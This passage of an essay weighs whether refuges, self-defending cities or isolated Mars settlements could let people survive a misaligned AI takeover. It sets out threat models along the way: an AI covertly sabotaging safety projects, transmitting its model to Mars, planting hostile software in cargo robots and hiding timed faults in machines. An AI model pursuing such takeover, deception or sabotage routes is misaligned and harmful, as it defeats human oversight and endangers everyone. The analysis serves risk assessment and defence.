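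He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 other people on average when nobody is immune, so these defences would bring this down to one or fewer and the disease would stop spreading. Sensors that read unfamiliar genetic material could also detect a disease that was spreading unnoticed.

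Buterin argues that an AI in a strong position might not attack at all if the attack had a good chance of partly failing. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war. These measures would not stop mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones, which he thinks people would have to counter in other ways.

Greenblatt's estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing people strengthens this argument. If killing everyone would gain an AI only a billionth of its future resources, the attack would not be worth even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything. But living people could also endanger the AI, for example by building a rival. If leaving them alone were riskier than attacking them, the same reasoning would favour an attack.

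#### The conditions for deterrence

Buterin names three conditions for the defences to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and they must not all be controlled by the same AI. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. It must also not have so much control over what people read and hear that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He is optimistic about the second condition because developers with advanced AI could find and fix flaws before releasing their software. For the third, he wants people to have AI assistants that are loyal to them and run on their own devices.

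Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a real attack would probably be messier than the one he helped write. But he notes that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the misaligned AIs would have years to sabotage the defences. They could run impressive safety projects but leave out the few that would stop them. In the discussion, Abram Demski adds that if all the best AIs belong to one coalition, people would be relying on that coalition to build the defences. Yudkowsky doubts that defence keeps pace even now, and asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

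They also disagree about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that trustworthy AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Tom Davidson replies that six months may matter little if new factories and equipment take years to build. Davidson's reply is most convincing before the leading AI has a large robot industry.

If Buterin's three conditions hold, people can still resist the AI, so it does not yet have lasting control. His proposal is a way to prevent such control, or at least to stop a takeover before it is complete. It offers little to people who already live under an AI that runs the police, the networks and the news.

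#### Whether small refuges would add to this

A bunker with 150 people would add almost nothing to deterrence, because the survivors could not hurt an AI. A small refuge that could hurt the AI, such as a missile submarine, could deter it but would also give it a reason to find the refuge first.

In cities that control their own air, power and police, millions of people who survive an attack could cut off data centres, repair their defences and work with other cities. Their defensive equipment would also protect them from ordinary pandemics, so it would be worth buying even if no AI ever attacked.

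Residents of refuges could still help these cities by testing filters through years of use and storing offline copies of important software. Those copies might help a city restore its defences after a cyberattack, as an offline server in Ghana helped Maersk recover. But a city could keep its own copies for much less than the cost of an underground refuge.

### Alive but not free

In the *AI 2027* ending where the AI wins, humanity loses control of its future at the end of 2027, more than two years before the AI attacks. During that time, politicians and managers still appear to be in charge, and people who no longer work receive generous incomes. If the AI had never attacked, billions of people might have lived long and comfortable lives, but the permanent loss of control would still have been an existential catastrophe.

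In this situation the air is safe and there is plenty of food, so a refuge has nothing to protect people from. Residents who sealed the door would keep some freedom inside, but only as long as the AI allowed it, and they could not restore anyone else's freedom.

An AI's mercy could also take forms that few people would choose. After the attack in *AI 2027*, the AI fills offices with human-like creatures bred to approve of everything it does. The scenario says they are to humans what corgis are to wolves. An AI that wanted to preserve something human might consider such creatures good enough.

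Under a human tyranny, people can hope to outlive the ruler, and families in a refuge could pass on books and the memory of self-government until the ruler died. An AI need not age, and it could copy its goals into each new version of itself, so the families could preserve this knowledge for centuries and never get the chance to use it.

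## Whether distance or silence would protect another world from an AI

An AI that controlled the Earth could probably find, starve or overheat any refuge on it, which is a reason to consider hiding on another planet. Musk has described Mars as a refuge from AI since at least 2017, although in 2012 an AI researcher had given him a reason to doubt that it would work.

### Musk's case for Mars and Hassabis's reply

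Over lunch in 2012, Musk told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that settling Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, reports that Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

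In other accounts, Hassabis's reply is stronger. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, report that he said the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told a similar story in which Hassabis says his AI could build its own rocket. If AI threatened only Earth, it would be another reason to go to Mars, but going may not help if AI can follow people there.

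Hassabis's own account supports the stronger version. According to Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work*, he recalled asking Musk, "What if AI was the thing that went wrong?" and adding that an AI would probably find a way to reach Mars. The article dates the meeting to 2014, but it must have happened earlier, because Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google announced its purchase of the company that January.

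Musk later used AI as an argument for Mars anyway. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017) summarises a Vanity Fair article in which he called for a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. In March 2023 he told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", and that he was starting an AI company because he also needed to make AI safe.

The investor Peter Thiel says Musk changed his mind in 2024 and came to believe that "the socialist US government, the woke AI would follow you to Mars" (UnHerd, 2025). UnHerd links this change to the conversation with Hassabis, although that had taken place 12 years earlier. Even if Musk did lose faith in Mars as an escape, he kept planning to settle it. In a December 2026 interview, he named uncontrolled AI, natural disasters and world war as threats to humanity and proposed storing human knowledge on other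 worlds, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

### How an AI could get there

A radio or laser signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. A command or a small computer virus could therefore arrive before anyone on Mars knew something had gone wrong on Earth.

A whole AI system would take longer to send. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills about eight trillion bits at one byte per parameter. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft sent data to Earth by laser at 25 million bits per second from 226 million kilometres away, a typical distance for Mars. A link from Earth to Mars at that speed could deliver the model in less than four days.

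The model would also need a computer to run on. A single AI server of the kind data centres were installing in 2025 can hold a model of this size and uses about 15 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of the electricity that Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people would need. A shortage of power would therefore not keep the AI out, though the lack of such a server might.

An AI could also send machines. The trip to Mars would take months, but machines need no food, air or way home. An attacker might need only one landing, compared with the more than 1,500 that Turyshev's settlement could need. A solid 10-tonne block of metal hitting Mars at six kilometres per second would release about as much energy as 40 tonnes of TNT, easily enough to break open a pressurised building.

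The AI might not have to build anything new to attack the settlement. If the settlement was expecting a cargo ship, the AI could put hostile software in the robots aboard.

### Rendall's case for cutting contact

Ord considers the risk from misaligned AI almost completely correlated across planets. Matthew Rendall disagrees, because a signal can do nothing unless somebody receives it. He expects some groups to leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or to protect humanity from dangers like this one. Many might refuse all contact with other worlds. If there were enough settlements, only a minority would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

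Rendall accepts that isolation would be imperfect. Even the totalitarian states of the 20th century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign broadcasts, and a misaligned AI might be very good at tricking people into tuning in. But he thinks some settlements could use their own advanced AI to block the misaligned AI's messages. Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and still survive for a long time.

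Giving up technology would require a world with breathable air, and nobody knows of one other than Earth.

Using an AI to guard a settlement would require knowing how to build a trustworthy one, and people who could do that on Mars could probably have done it on Earth too. A guard trained by the same methods as Earth's AI might also have the same faults. A guard makes most sense if one careless developer caused Earth's disaster while others knew how to build AI safely. Even then, each settlement that built a guard would risk creating a misaligned AI of its own.

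### If the AI sends machines

A reader of Rendall's argument asked why a hostile AI would need anyone to receive its messages when it could send an automated weapon, which would be far easier to transport than a human colony. Rendall replied that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down people who had cut themselves off in distant parts of the solar system. Rendall added that an attack over such distances might favour the defenders, provided they could see it coming and still had modern technology.

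Any AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably do so throughout the solar system, because settlements elsewhere would be much more fragile. Distance would not protect them for long, since a spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years.

#### How much warning a settlement would get

A long journey helps the defenders only if they notice the weapon early. At six kilometres per second, an object first seen a million kilometres away arrives in about 46 hours. In 2008 astronomers for the first time found an asteroid before it hit the Earth, with roughly 20 hours' notice of an object about four metres across. A small settlement might have fewer telescopes, and a weapon could be smaller and darker than the asteroid.

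Spacecraft that slow down to land are easier to spot, because their engines are hot and bright. A settlement that watched for them could have weeks or months to prepare. But it would need a way to stop them, and the attacker could send many at once. The defenders' advantage therefore depends on their own industry as well as on distance.

#### Why an AI might bother

The reader also pointed out that the question of motive applies to Earth. If an AI had no reason to kill people on a remote island in the Indian Ocean, humanity would survive without Mars. If it killed the islanders because it wanted the resources around them, it might want the resources of other planets too.

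Mars would not be much of an obstacle to an industry that kept growing. Its surface is almost as large as all the land on Earth, so an industry that had covered Earth's land and was still doubling every year could cover Mars with one more doubling, once it had established itself there. It might expand instead to places with stronger sunlight or less gravity, but settlers on Mars could not count on that.

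A settlement would help most if an AI destroyed humanity on Earth, by war or by ruining the environment, but had no interest in the settlers' world. This could happen if, for example, the AI only wanted to remove people who might interfere with it, but it is a much narrower case than AI risk as a whole.

#### Why more settlements would help only so far

The earlier formula for several refuges with a common cause of failure also fits this dispute. Here the common cause, with probability a, is that the AI sends machines that destroy every settlement. If each of N settlements has a chance s of being both self-sufficient and cut off from hostile messages, the chance that at least one survives is

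(1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The table uses an invented value of 20% for s.

| Settlements | The AI never sends machines (a = 0) | a = 50% | a = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 50% | 10% |

Rendall is right that silence can make a big difference when the only threat is a message. With ten settlements, the number he suggests for the solar system, at least one would probably stay out of contact. But if the AI is 90% likely to send machines that destroy every settlement, a hundred settlements are hardly better than ten. Any disagreement with Rendall is mostly about how likely the AI is to send such machines, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

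Both sides also assume that the settlements can survive without Earth. If none can, s and every figure in the table are zero.

### Why a young settlement could not stay silent

Early settlements would depend on Earth for software updates, repair instructions and medical advice as well as supplies. Becker's *Guardian* article *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* notes that the user agreement for SpaceX's Starlink internet service calls Mars "a free planet", but that residents of Musk's colony would depend on SpaceX for everything, including air. An AI that controlled the company could end such a colony by cancelling deliveries.

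The plans Musk described in July 2026 would create this kind of dependence. According to TMTPost, he aimed to send the first supplies to the Moon and Mars by the end of the year, and tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within a decade. With so much traffic, the base would not be very isolated.

#### Robots and computers in space

Robots could make a settlement less dependent on Earth by mining, building and doing repairs. Musk's company Tesla has been developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, but Fortune (2026) reports that production has repeatedly fallen behind schedule. In January Musk said production would be "agonizingly slow" at first.

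A settlement's robots would give a hostile AI something to control, as they would in a bunker. Checking every software update would reduce this danger, but a young settlement may not have the programmers and test equipment to do it.

SpaceX also plans to put AI computers in Earth orbit. TMTPost reports that the company intends to launch the first AI satellites in 2027 and large numbers over the following two years. InternetUA reports that the planned network is named Starmind and that some experts doubt its schedule and feasibility.

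An AI that destroyed the electricity grid on Earth would be harder to outlast if it could keep running on solar-powered computers in orbit. But SpaceX designs its Starlink satellites to last only about five years. If the AI's satellites were similar, and nobody launched replacements, most would probably fail within a decade. A settlement that could live without Earth for longer than that might outlast the AI, unless the AI could build and launch new satellites.

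#### When to stop listening

A settlement could stay in contact with Earth and plan to cut the link at the first sign of trouble. Like a pandemic shelter that fills only after an alarm, this plan fails if the warning comes too late. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people lose control more than two years before the AI attacks, and few of them notice. A settlement on Mars would go on installing software the AI had written during those years.

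Even complete silence might come too late, because an AI could hide a fault in a pump or a robot before the machine left Earth and set the fault to act on a certain date without a signal. To rule this out, the settlers would have to inspect every important machine or replace it with one they had made themselves. They would also need to know that their inspection tools were safe.

#### Why large settlements are harder to isolate

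A settlement that relied only on silence would become less secure as it grew, because each additional resident would raise the chance that someone secretly contacts Earth, just as each person entering a shelter raises the chance that someone brings in a disease. Yet building an independent industry takes many people. A breach would not necessarily be fatal, since a message might persuade one person without reaching the machines that supply the air.

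Guarding against this might require constant surveillance, which would bring back the danger of tyranny. Letting people listen to Earth on radios that aren't connected to the computers would be better, though it would stop only hostile software and not persuasion.

### Which would come first

A settlement can protect people from AI only if it becomes independent before the AI takes control. The forecasts suggest that this is unlikely.

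| Event | Who gives the date | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates programming | Kokotajlo | About mid-2028 |
| AI has all human cognitive abilities | Hassabis, in 2025 | 2030 to 2035, possibly nearer 2030 |
| Self-sufficient city on the Moon | Musk | By 2036 |
| Thousands of people on Mars | Musk | 2036 to 2038 |
| Broad local industry off Earth | Turyshev | After several decades |

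Even if every date in the table is right, both AI milestones come before the first self-sufficient city. Musk's dates for space have often been too early, and Turyshev gives no date for independence. AI with human abilities might not take over immediately, so a settlement could still become self-sufficient in time. But the settlers would be most dependent on Earth in the years when many researchers expect the danger from AI to be high.

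The value of a settlement can vary several-fold depending on when it becomes independent and when the risk from AI falls. Suppose there is a 3% chance that AI destroys humanity on Earth, with half of the remaining risk falling in each successive decade. If a settlement became independent in 10 years, 1.5 percentage points of that risk would remain. If it could survive one such disaster in five, it would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.3 points. A settlement with the same chance of survival that took 30 years to become independent would reduce the risk by less than 0.08 points. But if the same 3% were spread evenly over a century, the 30-year settlement would reduce the risk by 0.42 points.

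Anyone who thinks dangerous AI is many decades away therefore has more reason to value Mars. A pause in AI development would also give the settlers more time, but the ten-year pause that *AI 2040* recommends would be too short by Turyshev's estimate.

AI might also help people settle space faster. It could design better life-support systems and run the robots that build a town, perhaps turning decades of work into years. But an AI that could do that would nearly be able to run an industry without people, which is one of the main things it would need to take over. Settlers who used it to become independent of Earth would have to trust it with the machines that kept them alive.

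### Garrett's argument from the silence of the stars

The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks the same race may explain why nobody has detected signs of other civilisations. In a 2024 paper in the journal *Acta Astronautica*, he proposed that technical civilisations tend to develop superintelligent AI before they can live securely on more than one planet, and that the AI then destroys them. On this view, such civilisations typically last less than 200 years.

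Short-lived civilisations would be hard to find. If a new one appeared somewhere in the galaxy every 100 years on average and each lasted 200 years, only about two would exist at any time. They would probably be thousands of light years apart, so their signals would be easy to miss.

Garrett concludes that humanity should regulate AI quickly and spread to other planets. He suggests that isolated outposts could be used to test advanced AI without endangering everyone at once. This would work only if the AI could not leave by radio or take control of a ship, so the outpost would have to send nothing out, which is the reverse of Rendall's isolation.

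AI does not easily explain the silence, because an AI that outlived its makers might build on other planets and around other stars, which could make it easier to detect than the civilisation it replaced. AI can explain why astronomers see nothing only if such AIs usually die out too, stay close to home or keep very quiet. Spreading out would offer settlers real protection from an AI that died out or stayed at home, since it would be less likely to follow them, but they would have much less chance against one that spread quietly.

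The silence is therefore weak evidence that AIs don't usually expand across the galaxy. But civilisations of any kind may just be rare, in which case the silence isn't evidence about AI at all. And even if AIs usually stay within their own solar systems, one built on Earth could still reach Mars.

### A settlement that could meet Rendall's conditions

The settlement most likely to survive would make everything it needed, including computers, and would have checked or replaced every machine from Earth. No message from outside could reach its control systems. It would have telescopes to watch for approaching spacecraft and some way to stop them. It would also be on a world with little of use to an AI.

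No space agency or company has announced plans for a settlement like this. SpaceX's business depends on traffic between worlds, so it would earn little from a settlement that accepted neither deliveries nor internet service. Building broad local industry would take several decades even with Earth's help, so settlers are unlikely to be able to survive in isolation before the second half of this century. They could do so sooner if AI sped up the work, but using AI would bring its own risks.

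Settlements around other stars would be harder to reach, but establishing them would take much longer. At the speed of Voyager 1, one of the fastest spacecraft to leave the solar system, a trip to the nearest star would take more than 70,000 years. A head start would not guarantee safety either. If settlers left at 1% of the speed of light, they would be one light year away after a century. A probe launched then at 10% of the speed of light would catch up in about 11 years, if the AI knew where they had gone.
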